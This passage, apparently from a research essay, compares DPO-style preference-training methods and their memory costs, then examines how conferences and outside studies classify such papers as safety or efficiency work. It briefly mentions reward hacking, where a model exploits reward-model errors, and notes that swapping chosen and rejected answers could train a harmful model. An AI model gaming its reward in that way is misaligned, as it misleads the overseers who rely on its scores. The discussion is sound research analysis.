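At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta=1$, the implied probability that raters prefer the chosen answer rises to 80 per cent, and the loss falls to 0.22. With $\beta=0.1$, that probability is only 53 per cent and the loss is 0.63, so training keeps raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. At this lower $\beta$, matching the 73 per cent preference that came from scores of 1.2 and 0.2 requires making answer A about 22,000 times more likely relative to B than it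 was at the start, which is the same ratio the RLHF objective gave.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of comparisons, without generating new answers during training. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly produce larger updates. The DPO paper reports that the model's text can degenerate without this weighting.

DPO matches RLHF exactly only at the optimum, and only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO does not enforce the penalty before it reaches the optimum, which makes overfitting easier. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can lower it by making both less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

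*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks how long a printer takes to print 200 pages at 17 a minute. Two answers both correctly reach 12 minutes, and a reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.91. DPO widened the gap between their log-probabilities from 29 to 322, but the log-probability of the higher-scoring answer fell from −14.3 to −121.5. Training on raters' slight preference for the wording of one correct answer over another had made the model much less likely to give even the preferred one. MaPPO pushes down the rejected answer's probability less when the two scores are close.

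### Variants of DPO

Researchers have published many such repairs. The best known is SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, which drops the reference model as well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^{+}|}\log\pi(y^{+}\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^{-}|}\log\pi(y^{-}\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. An answer's score is now its average log-probability per token, and the chosen answer must score higher than the rejected one by a margin, $\gamma$. The score is averaged because long texts have low total probability. Without averaging, the models wrote long, repetitive answers, and in one setting their win rate on a chat test fell from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent.

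Meng and colleagues had a reason besides efficiency for removing the reference model. DPO trains a model using its probabilities relative to a reference model's, but the trained model generates answers using only its own probabilities. On their training data, a DPO model gave the chosen answer a higher average log-probability than the rejected one in only about half the pairs.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *AlphaDPO* that SimPO uses the same margin for every pair, however strong the preference. Their method combines the original reference with the model in training to form an adjustable reference, so the margin varies from pair to pair. ORPO, another variant, adds the preference term to the stage in which the model imitates good answers, and also needs no reference model.

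Lambert describes many of these variants as one-line changes to the loss and thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take 14 GB. If every model is this size, the weights take 56 GB for PPO's four models, 28 GB for DPO's two, and 14 GB for SimPO's one.

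Training a model takes much more memory than storing its weights. *ZeRO* (2019) gives a figure of 16 bytes for each trained parameter, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses. The weight takes 2 bytes, and its gradient, the adjustment computed from the latest examples, takes another 2. The remaining 12 hold optimizer state, with 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for running averages of past gradients. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes 112 GB to train, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold, while a frozen one still takes 14 GB.

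| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Weights only | With gradients and optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 2 | 56 GB | 252 GB |
| Reinforcement learning without a critic | 1 | 2 | 42 GB | 140 GB |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 28 GB | 126 GB |
| SimPO | 1 | 0 | 14 GB | 112 GB |

Removing the critic saves the most memory because it is the only extra model that has to be trained. Removing the reference model halves DPO's memory use counting only weights, but reduces the full total by just 11 per cent. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Meng and colleagues measured savings of about 10 per cent in memory and about 20 per cent in running time. They note in a footnote that DPO could match SimPO's memory use by running the reference model separately from training. Lambert recommends this because a frozen model's probabilities never change, so developers can compute them once and store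 them. Lambert estimates that this saves about half of peak memory, which is plausible only where optimizer state is small.

Optimizer state is small when developers train with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The four models in Santacroce and colleagues' LoRA experiments took 53 GB, close to the simple count. The team noticed that switching off the added weights turns the actor back into the reference model, and they cut memory use to 16 GB by sharing one base model among all four roles. They used the freed memory to process four examples at a time instead of one, which reduced the time per example from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning stage with LoRA matched the standard method's results with 74 to 80 per cent of its peak memory.

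The table leaves out the memory used by activations, the intermediate results of each calculation. Santacroce and colleagues estimated this at about 100 GB for full PPO. They estimated that the models themselves take 112 GB, less than half the table's figure, so totals like these depend on the set-up as well as the method.

DPO's advantage has also shrunk. The survey by Liu, Fang and colleagues lists several newer reinforcement learning methods that need no critic, including DeepSeek's. RLVR also removes the reward model, so using it with one of these methods requires the same number of models as DPO. Training still takes longer than with DPO because the model has to write answers.

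Removing the reference model saves enough memory to matter when models are very large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the saving at 70 to 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, but warns that removing the reference also removes a safeguard against drift. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned SimPO runs, though they accept that a model trained this way could in principle exploit flaws in the objective.

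### Fewer human labels

Researchers have also found ways to reduce the number of comparisons people have to make, which the savings above leave unchanged. Raheja and Pochhi describe KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, so nobody has to assemble pairs. The more common approach is to have a strong language model make the comparisons. Lambert says that most current DPO training uses labels produced this way, and that they work as well as human ones.

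In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, a 2025 paper that Lambert summarizes, Geng, Ivison and colleagues argue that the quality gap between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them. A developer can take the chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assume that the larger model did better, so no rater has to look at the pair. The Allen Institute for AI used the technique for its Olmo 3 model in November 2025.

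This is an obvious success as efficiency research. Its value as alignment research is less certain, because the comparisons were meant to train the model on human judgements. A model trained on the difference between a large model's answers and a small one's learns to write more like the large model, so it will also repeat the large model's mistakes about what people want.

### Fewer samples in theory

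Theorists study how many comparisons any method would need to come within a given distance of the best model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using DPO. In the offline version, the starting model writes all the answers before training begins, while the on-policy version trains in rounds, with the latest model writing the answers for each round.

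The results depend on coverage, a number $C$ that is large when the starting model rarely gives the kinds of answers that distinguish the best model. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, offline DPO needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of

$$\frac{R^{2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}\quad\text{and}\quad C\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon},$$

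where $R$ limits how far the best model can be from the starting one. Take $C=10{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignore constants. Offline training needs a million comparisons, and on-policy training about 39,000. Halving the error raises the first figure to four million but the second only to about 46,000.

The improvement comes from updating the model that writes the answers. After one round the model is somewhat closer to the target, so its answers give the next round more information about the remaining difference. Offline training is limited by what the starting model wrote. Raheja and Pochhi cite a related theorem that offline methods need data covering everything any candidate model might write, while online methods need to cover only what the best one might write. They think this explains why PPO beats DPO when the comparisons lack variety.

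Kim and colleagues prove their result for a simplified class of models, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the labeller reproduces them faithfully. In their experiments, on-policy DPO also did better than offline DPO on practical tasks. The on-policy method can reduce the total number of comparisons, but it needs new labels in every round, which can make human labelling less practical. Kim and colleagues have AI labellers in mind for this, and they note that if the labeller's preferences differ from those of the people it stands in for, the model will converge on the labeller's.

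### What the papers test

Each of the five papers below proposes a new method. The table sets the motive in the abstract against the main tests.

| Paper | Motive in the abstract | Main tests | Harm or honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Direct Preference Optimization* | Control over a model's behaviour, by a simpler method than RLHF | Positive film reviews, summaries, helpfulness in dialogue | Not tested separately |
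| Santacroce and colleagues | Wider use of RLHF | Win rates on four datasets, overlap with reference summaries | Not tested separately |
| Meng and colleagues | Simpler, cheaper and more effective preference training | Three chat tests | One honesty test, in an appendix |
| Lan and colleagues | Alignment with human preferences, and better performance | The same three chat tests | Not among the main tests |
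| Wu and colleagues | Alignment with human preferences, with stable computation | Two of those chat tests | Not among the main tests |

The tests mostly measure whether a judge, usually another language model, prefers the answers. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answers to 805 questions with its own and picks the ones it prefers. Arena-Hard works in a similar way with 500 technical problems. In MT-Bench, a GPT-4 model gives answers to 80 questions a score out of ten. Lan and colleagues raised the AlpacaEval win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 18.24 per cent with DPO to 30.56 per cent with MaPPO. They call this an improvement in alignment performance, although the win rate measures only how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers the model's answers.

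The tests have weaknesses even as measures of chat quality. Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores barely distinguished the methods. On Arena-Hard, a rival method sometimes beat SimPO with answers about 50 per cent longer, and the researchers suspect that the test favours longer answers.

*Direct Preference Optimization* came closest to testing for harm. Its dialogue experiment used Anthropic's 170,000 conversations, in which raters had judged both helpfulness and harm, but GPT-4 then judged the trained model's answers on helpfulness. GPT-4 could mark a model down for refusing a dangerous request, even where the original raters preferred the refusal, so the win rate does not show whether DPO taught the model to avoid harm. The summarization results are more convincing because the paper compares GPT-4's verdicts with people's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per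 cent of the time.

Meng and colleagues ran the widest range of tests and were the most open about what their work left out. They write that SimPO "does not explicitly consider safety and honesty aspects", and that their training data mainly concerned helpfulness. Every kind of preference training improved on the starting model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, in some cases by over 10 per cent. General knowledge scores stayed almost the same. Nearly every method lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in at least one setting.

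The fall in mathematics scores makes it hard to call these methods capabilities research, if that means making models better at tasks in general. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, the models mainly became better at giving answers that judges like, and somewhat more truthful. Much of that is probably due to the data. *MDPO* (2025) adapts DPO to mathematical reasoning, and *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) applies the same family of losses to recommender systems, where the preferred item is the one a user is likely to want.

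### Wider safety training or better products

Supporters of this research argue that cheaper methods will lead more people to do safety training. Liu, Fang and colleagues write that DPO could "democratize alignment research". There is good evidence that cost was an obstacle. Lambert credits DPO with opening up post-training research in late 2023, when the first successful open models trained with it appeared.

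Safety training can also be more expensive than ordinary preference training. Dai and colleagues' *Safe RLHF* adds a cost model to PPO's usual four models, bringing the total to at least five. If each model has 7 billion parameters, the weights alone would need 70 GB of memory. A university group that cannot afford the hardware cannot do research on this kind of training. If a simpler loss gives similar results, the group can study refusals, honesty or bias on a few GPUs.

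Sceptics can reply that a more efficient method helps with every purpose. Anyone who swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a safety dataset can train a model to be harmful just as efficiently. Most adopters don't intend this, but they do want a better product, and the data and tests in these papers are about chat quality. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used DPO on written-out reasoning in 2025 to improve performance.

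Reducing the compute needed for training also doesn't solve the problem that Bai and colleagues found with errors too subtle for raters to notice. DPO treats each recorded choice as correct, much as a reward model does, so if raters miss an error, DPO will still teach it to the model, using less compute.

More efficient preference learning does least for safety at the companies with the most capable systems, because the largest laboratories could already do safety training. Lambert also thinks most laboratories have the engineers to use other methods that reach higher peak performance, and describes DPO as "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". Small groups clearly could not do this training before, but the safety benefit depends on what everyone outside those companies chooses to train for, and the five papers offer little evidence about that.

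The evidence supports classifying most of this work as efficiency research, or as research on chat quality, whatever the abstract says about alignment. Researchers with a new loss could make a stronger case for calling their work alignment with modest extra work. They could train on Ji and colleagues' separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and report whether harmful answers became rarer.

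## How conferences classify preference-learning papers

At least one team, Kim, Kim and colleagues in *SafeDPO*, has trained on separate safety labels and reported the effect on harm. SafeDPO aims to solve the same problem as *Safe RLHF* without its reward model and cost model. It needs only comparisons and a label for whether each answer is safe, and it adds one setting to ordinary preference training. In tests on a version of Ji and colleagues' PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, with models of up to 13 billion parameters, the team reports substantially safer answers and competitive helpfulness.

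SafeDPO is safety research in its purpose and tests, but much of its contribution is a simpler, more efficient procedure. The team presented it at ICLR 2026, where each submission has exactly one primary area. Other conferences offer different sets of areas to choose from.

### The lists side by side

Conferences publish a list of topics with each call for papers. The table compares the lists of ICLR, ACL, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its sources are NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025* and *Call For Papers 2026*, and the 2026 lists from ICML, ICLR's *Call for Papers* and ACL's *Main Conference* page. ICLR has two rows because its submission form lists different areas from its public call.

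| List | Safety or alignment | Language models | Nearest place for a saving in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | "Safety" is an example under social and economic aspects | An example under deep learning | Infrastructure |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Not named | A topic of their own, with multimodal models | Systems infrastructure |
| ICML 2026 | "Safety" is an example under trustworthy machine learning | Not named | Machine learning systems |
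| ICLR 2026, public call | "Societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy" | Language is one of several kinds of data | Infrastructure |
| ICLR 2026, submission form | "Alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations" | "Foundation or frontier models, including LLMs" | Infrastructure |
| ACL 2026 | "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" | An area of their own | "LLM Efficiency" |

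None of the 21 topics in the NeurIPS 2026 call names safety or alignment. The nearest are "Socio-technical aspects of AI" and "Human interaction in AI systems". In 2025, nearly all of the 12 topics came with examples in brackets, and safety was one of those examples. The organizers dropped almost all the examples in 2026, including fairness, interpretability and privacy, so the removal of safety is weak evidence of a shift away from it. In both years, they also described the list as incomplete and welcomed work that fit no category.

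For preference learning, the promotion of language models to a main heading probably matters more. In 2025, a team with a new variant of DPO would have had to choose between broad headings such as deep learning and reinforcement learning. In 2026, it could choose "Language and multimodal language models" without deciding whether the work was about safety.

ICLR has kept its wording on societal considerations in its call for the 2027 conference. The newer Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) instead begins the list of topics in its 2026 *Call for Papers* with "All about training", a heading that could cover a preference-training method whatever its purpose.

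The general machine learning conferences that list safety as a topic group it with fairness and privacy, as a social concern or a matter of trust. Most of their other headings describe a paper's method (reinforcement learning, optimization), type of contribution (datasets, infrastructure) or object of study (language models) rather than its purpose. One RLHF paper can therefore fit four or five headings, and the calls for papers contain no rule for choosing between them.

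### What the submission records show

The ICLR submission area with "alignment" in its name is very broad. Its 2026 submissions include *FedSumUp*, a way for devices with little computing power to contribute to a shared model without revealing their data, and a method for protecting photographs from AI editing. Neither is about making a model do what people intend. The form has a separate area for interpretability, so safety researchers who study the inner workings of models have another obvious place to submit their papers.

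ICML's form is much more detailed than its public list of ten topics. In a Hugging Face dataset of accepted ICML papers, the 2026 records have 84 different primary areas, most with a main heading and a subheading. Safety comes under "social aspects", although the public call uses the phrase "trustworthy machine learning". Security has its own subheading, and accountability, transparency and interpretability share another. A paper on getting past a language model's refusals is under security, while one on provoking false statements is under safety.

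With so many areas, similar papers can end up far apart:

- **False statements by models.** *REALISTA*, which searches for prompts that make language models invent facts, is under safety. A method for keeping language models factual is under large language models. A third paper, on detecting objects that a model wrongly reports seeing in an image, is under robustness.
- **Training language agents.** Two papers use reinforcement learning to train language models for long tasks. *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* is under reinforcement learning, and *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* is under large language models.
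- **Fake images.** One detector of AI-generated images is under safety and two others are under computer vision.

Efficiency research is also spread across different areas. *FOAM*, which reduces the memory needed to train language models, is classified under large language models, and *OServe*, which makes them cheaper to run, is under optimization. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* speeds up language models by switching off part of their internal activity, and its keywords include "Efficient AI", but it is classified under the miscellaneous part of social aspects, for no reason that is clear from its abstract.

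Some choices of area may come from reading a label literally. *Social Hippocampus Memory Learning* is about software agents that improve by exchanging what they have learned, and it is also listed under social aspects. The agents are social in a sense, but the area otherwise covers topics such as safety and transparency.

These cases show that the problem is wider than RLHF. Any subject that several communities study will have papers in several areas. The cases come from one part of a long list, so they don't establish how often a paper's area is misleading.

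### ACL's two lists

ACL's 2026 list is the most explicit about alignment. Its 34 entries list "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" separately from "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness", while ICLR combines all of these topics in one area. EMNLP, a sister conference on language processing, had already included the safety and alignment heading in its 2025 *Call for Main Conference Papers*.

ACL authors also use a second list of areas. They first submit a paper to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared service that arranges reviews for several conferences. They can then commit the reviewed paper to a conference, whose chairs decide whether to accept it. ARR's current list has no heading for safety or alignment, but it does have "Efficient Methods for NLP" (natural language processing). ARR and ACL do not explain in their calls how the two lists correspond.

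ACL Rolling Review (ARR) gives authors more help choosing an area than the other organizers do in their calls. Its *Area Keywords at ARR* (2024) lists keywords for each of the 26 areas ARR had in April 2024. ARR had just added language modelling as an area, after many requests.

In this list, "reinforcement learning" is a keyword under machine learning for NLP. "Human-in-the-loop", the nearest phrase to human feedback, appears there and under dialogue systems and human-centred NLP. Fine-tuning and red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, are under language modelling, and training with fewer parameters or less data is under efficient methods. The words "safety", "preference" and "reward" do not appear, although ChatGPT had by then been out for almost a year and a half. "Alignment" appears once, in "word/phrase alignment", which means matching up words or phrases between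 texts.

ARR also works through some difficult cases:

1. If a task has an area of its own, that area usually takes both new models and new data for the task. A paper centred on how to collect data may belong under resources instead.
2. A paper on generating text in several languages belongs under generation if it concentrates on how to generate text, and under multilingualism if it concentrates on the languages.
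3. A paper on training with little data belongs under efficiency if the researchers only simulated the shortage with a well-supplied language. Work that brings something new to a neglected language belongs under multilingualism.

Under the first rule, Stiennon and colleagues' work on Reddit summaries would belong under summarization, even though they were partly thinking about the errors of future AI systems. Ji and colleagues' safety dataset could belong under resources. In every case the advice is to consider what a paper concentrates on, and authors need not consider why they did the work, so the rules would rarely separate alignment research from other research that uses the same methods.

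On ARR's form, authors can mark one or more types of contribution in addition to the area, such as theory, data resources, or approaches for settings with little computing power. A paper like SafeDPO could therefore record that its method needs little computing power without choosing efficiency as its area, which a form with only a single primary area does not allow.

### A separate track for alignment

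The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has a separate alignment track with its own standards. At the January 2026 conference, the track covers eight topics (AAAI, 2025). The first, "Value alignment and reward modeling", covers how to model diverse human preferences accurately and make AI systems follow them. Others include supervising very capable systems, interpretability, governance and superintelligence. "Preference Modeling" is one of the 12 keywords that authors can choose, so AAAI explicitly counts the central technique of RLHF as alignment research.

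The call also distinguishes alignment from capabilities more directly than the other conferences' lists do. The organizers wanted alignment problems to rank as fundamental research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research".

Reviewers for the track judge papers by four criteria:

- whether the problem is central to building safe and secure AI systems that are aligned with human values
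- whether the paper engages with earlier alignment research
- whether the method or analysis is new
- whether the evaluation is good enough to show that the work helps to achieve or understand alignment

The last criterion could be demanding for preference-learning papers. A reviewer who thinks alignment means satisfying users might accept a higher win rate on AlpacaEval as evidence, while one concerned with safety might ask for a test of harm or honesty. The call allows both readings because it puts preference modelling and superintelligence in the same track. Still, it sets a standard that a paper can fail to meet, whereas at a conference that lists alignment as one option in a menu, authors can choose the label without meeting a separate standard.

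AAAI did not transfer papers between the main track and the alignment track, so authors had to commit to the label early. AAAI's 2025 conference had an alignment track with the same keyword for preference modelling. Two of that year's five chairs were from Anthropic, and a third was the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The track continues in 2027, with decisions due on 30 November 2026, according to AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment*. The main call lists alignment as one of three technical tracks, alongside AI for social impact and the main track.

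### How a paper gets its label

In all these systems the authors apply the label themselves, before anyone has reviewed the paper. ARR's process shows most clearly what happens next:

1. The authors fill in a field on the form that asks for "the most relevant research area / track", as ACL Rolling Review words it.
2. ARR uses the answer to help match the paper with reviewers and an area chair, who oversees the reviews. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Peer review process participants*, new area chairs fill in a form stating which areas they have the expertise to handle.
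3. The reviewers write their reviews and the area chair writes a summary review.
4. If the authors revise the paper and send it back, it goes to the same reviewers and area chair where possible, unless the authors ask for new ones. The first choice of area can therefore affect more than one round.

The conferences need a sorting system like this because of their size. ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 19,525 submissions, 21,674 reviewers and 1,634 area chairs, or about 12 papers for each area chair. The label's main purpose is to get each paper to people who can judge it, not to measure how much safety research exists.

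The administrative purpose also explains why a sensible choice of area can look wrong to outsiders. Suppose a team writes a paper that proves a new property of the DPO loss and describes the work as a step towards safer AI. Reviewers in an optimization area are likely to know how to check the proof, while those in a safety area are more likely to ask whether the result makes any model less harmful and may be less able to find an error in the mathematics. The team could reasonably choose optimization and still claim to be doing safety research.

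Authors may also choose an area for less scholarly reasons, such as expecting friendlier reviewers or weaker competition there, or wanting the prestige that "safety" carries with some employers and funders. This is inference, as there seems to be no measurement of how often authors choose strategically. A good test would compare acceptance rates for similar papers in different areas, but neither ICLR's official totals nor the most detailed unofficial count gives rates by area. Haste explains the odd placements in ICML's records at least as well as strategy does.

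Conference rules limit some ways of using track choice to improve a paper's chances. NeurIPS does not let authors move a paper between its main track and its tracks for datasets or position papers, and it may reject a paper submitted to more than one of them. AAAI's 2026 limit of ten submissions per author covered the main track and both special tracks together, so authors could not submit more papers by using the alignment track.

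### ICLR 2026 in numbers

The most detailed count of ICLR 2026 submissions by area comes from an anonymous forum user. root (2025), in *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a post on a forum about peer review, analysed 19,658 papers. These are the areas that a preference-learning paper would be most likely to choose:

| Primary area | Submissions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation or frontier models, including language models | 3,962 | 20.2% |
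| Alignment, fairness, safety, privacy and societal considerations | 1,512 | 7.7% |
| Datasets and benchmarks | 1,496 | 7.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,291 | 6.6% |
| Optimization | 884 | 4.5% |

ICLR's fact sheet has no breakdown by area, so it can't confirm these figures, but the overall totals roughly agree. The official total is 19,525, and Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, which uses the conference's submission records, gives 19,809. The gap of about 1.5 per cent may come from counting on different dates or treating withdrawn papers differently. Unless the difference is concentrated in one area, the shares should be about right.

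These figures are totals for whole areas and don't measure RLHF research directly. The first row includes every kind of research on large models, and the second includes work on fairness and privacy unrelated to preferences. Suppose one in five papers in the alignment area, or about 300, were about preference learning. The foundation-model area would contain just as many if only one in 13 of its papers were on the topic. So even if preference learning made up a much larger share of the alignment area, most papers on it could be elsewhere.

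The post also says that over 70 per cent of submissions in reinforcement learning, alignment and safety involve language models, but it does not explain the calculation. If the figure is even roughly correct, most authors in those areas could have chosen the foundation-model area instead, and that area's 3,962 papers would be only part of that year's research on language models.

PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) searched about 2,260 ICLR papers on language models (a total implied by its percentages) for keywords. It found 503 on alignment, RLHF or preference optimization, and 225 on safety, jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) or red teaming. A paper could be in both groups, and the blog's figures do not show directly how many were. But even if all 225 safety papers were among the 503, the other 278, or 55 per cent, would have no safety keyword. The true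 share is probably higher, since some work on jailbreaks has nothing to do with preference training.

The blog's first group would also include papers that use "alignment" only as the name of a training stage, so it is better evidence of how popular the techniques are than of how many people work on safety.

### Eight papers and their labels

Eight papers from 2026 illustrate how conferences label this work. They are not a representative sample, so the number of papers in each area doesn't show how common that choice is. The table covers six whose primary area and keywords are both on record. The ICML records come from Hugging Face's dataset, and the record for *Submodular Function Minimization with Dueling Oracle* comes from Hugging Face's similar dataset of accepted ICLR papers.

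| Paper | Conference | Primary area | Authors' keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* | ICLR (submission) | Alignment, fairness, safety, privacy and societal considerations | RLHF; LLM; alignment |
| *One-Shot Style Personalization for RL Agents* | ICLR (submission) | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning; agent alignment |
| *Submodular Function Minimization with Dueling Oracle* | ICLR | Optimization | Submodular minimization; dueling oracle; preference-based optimization |
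| *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* | ICML | Deep learning: large language models | Multi-objective alignment; multi-objective optimization; LLM preference alignment; AI safety |
| *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* | ICML | Applications: language, speech and dialogue | Preference optimization; RLHF |
| *Anomaly-Preference Image Generation* | ICML | Applications: computer vision | Anomaly detection; diffusion models |

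*Unifying Stable Optimization* is the only one of the six papers in an area whose name includes safety or alignment. It addresses unstable training and reward hacking, where a model earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. Reward hacking is a classic safety problem, seen in the Pong agent of 2017, so the authors' choice of area is easy to defend, although optimization would also have suited the paper.

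*Reward-free Alignment* deals with conflicts between the things people want from a model. The best-known example in this field is the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. According to the abstract, adding up the objectives with weights can make training unstable and lead to poor compromises. The paper's authors listed "AI safety" as a keyword but chose large language models as the primary area, so a search limited to ICML's safety area would miss the paper.

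*Conditional Equivalence* has the most surprising recorded area, which falls under applications, beside work on speech and dialogue. The paper proves that DPO matches RLHF only under an assumption that often fails in practice, so it is a work of theory about a training method. ICML's form offers subheadings for theory and for large language models, and the paper's full title ends with "Provable Alignment". Whoever chose the area may have thought of preference training as a language-processing topic and stopped at the first heading that mentioned language.

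The remaining three papers use preferences with no obvious connection to safety or chatbots. *One-Shot Style Personalization* teaches an agent to act in a particular style from a single example, and presents this as an extension of training on preferences. *Anomaly-Preference Image Generation* adapts preference optimization to produce realistic pictures of rare faults, which can help train other systems to detect such faults.

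*Submodular Function Minimization with Dueling Oracle*, by Kaien Sho and Shinji Ito, is the most abstract of these papers. A submodular function gives a value to each set of items, and an item adds less to the value the more items the set already has. The paper studies how to find the set with the lowest value using only noisy comparisons between two sets. A "transfer function" links the difference in value to the outcome of each comparison, as the function $\sigma$ in the Bradley-Terry model does when a rater compares two answers. The paper thus shares some of its mathematics with RLHF, but nobody would call it alignment research.

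The other two of the eight were oral presentations at ICLR. An unofficial site for the conference's orals gives their keywords but not their primary areas. One of them, *SafeDPO*, has the keywords "safety alignment", "LLM fine-tuning", "preferences", "large language models" and "AI safety". None of these refers to efficiency, even though the abstract stresses how many components the method removes. The team evidently wanted readers to find the paper by its purpose.

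The other comes from *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, by Yang, Lin and colleagues. A few words may account for most of the difference in quality between two answers, so this version of DPO estimates how much each token matters and gives the important ones more weight. It also adds a loss term that moves the model's output towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one.

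The abstract opens by calling alignment with human preferences crucial for "safe and effective AI interactions". The keywords include RLHF, DPO and "human preference alignment", but nothing about safety. The team tested the method on following instructions, avoiding common falsehoods, writing code, general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics. Only the falsehoods test has much to do with safety, and the rest are standard capability measures.

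The abstract could also easily mislead someone into filing the paper under efficiency. It describes the method as more "computationally efficient" than DPO and other RLHF methods, but the limitations reported from the paper include a training time about twice that of standard DPO. Yang and colleagues may mean that the method gets more improvement from the same data, or that it needs less compute than full reinforcement learning.

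A search for alignment research among the eight papers gives different results depending on the field and term used. Searching the recorded areas for safety or alignment finds only *Unifying Stable Optimization*. Searching the titles for "alignment" finds *Reward-free Alignment* and *Conditional Equivalence* instead. Searching the keywords for "alignment" finds five papers, including the one on an agent's style, while searching them for "safety" finds two, *SafeDPO* and *Reward-free Alignment*. ICML lists *Reward-free Alignment* under large language models.

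## What researchers find when they reclassify the papers

Outside researchers can avoid these inconsistencies by ignoring the authors' choices and sorting every paper by one rule. Several teams have used language models to sort tens of thousands of conference papers this way. But the teams' rules differ widely, including on topics close to preference learning.

### Broad and narrow definitions

Early counts defined safety broadly. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three academic databases for work published between 1985 and 2019. They covered eleven topics, including fairness, privacy, explainability, robustness and value alignment, and adjusted their queries until about 90 per cent of sampled results were relevant. The search was broad enough that "decision trees" and "fuzzy systems" were among the most common keywords. Value alignment was one of the smaller topics,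 but it was growing, and the team expected research on learning rewards from people's preferences to be very important to it. The idea behind RLHF therefore clearly belonged to safety research in 2020, though few people worked on it.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) also defines safety research broadly, as research on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions, with minimal adverse side effects, in real-world conditions. Nearly any RLHF project would qualify, since answering users' questions is part of a chatbot's intended function. By this definition, safety research made up about 2 per cent of AI research, and its volume grew by 315 per cent between 2017 and 2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*.

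*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studies how often safety researchers and ethics researchers work together, which required telling the two groups apart. It defines safety as technical work on making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well-behaved, with value alignment, robustness, interpretability and avoiding catastrophe as examples.

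Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, uses a much narrower definition. A safety paper has to be about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misalignment, misuse, loss of human control, help with making weapons, and catastrophe. *Whose Safety?* argues that the safety field neglects racism against Black people. Silva does not endorse the definition, which dominates AI companies' safety policies, but uses it to find out what it excludes.

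Papers that fail Silva's test for safety go into one of three other classes. Ethics covers harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Reliability covers robustness, uncertainty and explanation in narrow or deployed models. Everything else goes into "general ML", which includes papers on performance, efficiency, generalization, theory, datasets and scientific applications.

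A forum study from 2026 uses four very similar classes but calls the last one "general capabilities". That name is misleading because the class takes any paper that isn't about safety, ethics or reliability, and nobody checks whether the paper makes models more capable. A proof about the convergence of DPO and a recipe for a stronger chatbot would both go there. Both studies therefore measure only how much preference-learning research fell outside their definitions of safety, not how much of it is capabilities research.

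| | Roytburg and Miller | Forum study | Silva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 102,329 | 55,794 | 69,290 |
| Source | 12 conferences, 2020–2025, including some workshops | ICLR and ICML, 2019–2026; NeurIPS, 2019–2025 | Main tracks of 10 conferences, 2020–2025 |
| Idea of safety | Broad | Narrow | Narrow |
| Classifier | Keywords, then Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
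| Safety papers | 2,874, plus 609 mixed with ethics | 2,328 | 2,182 |

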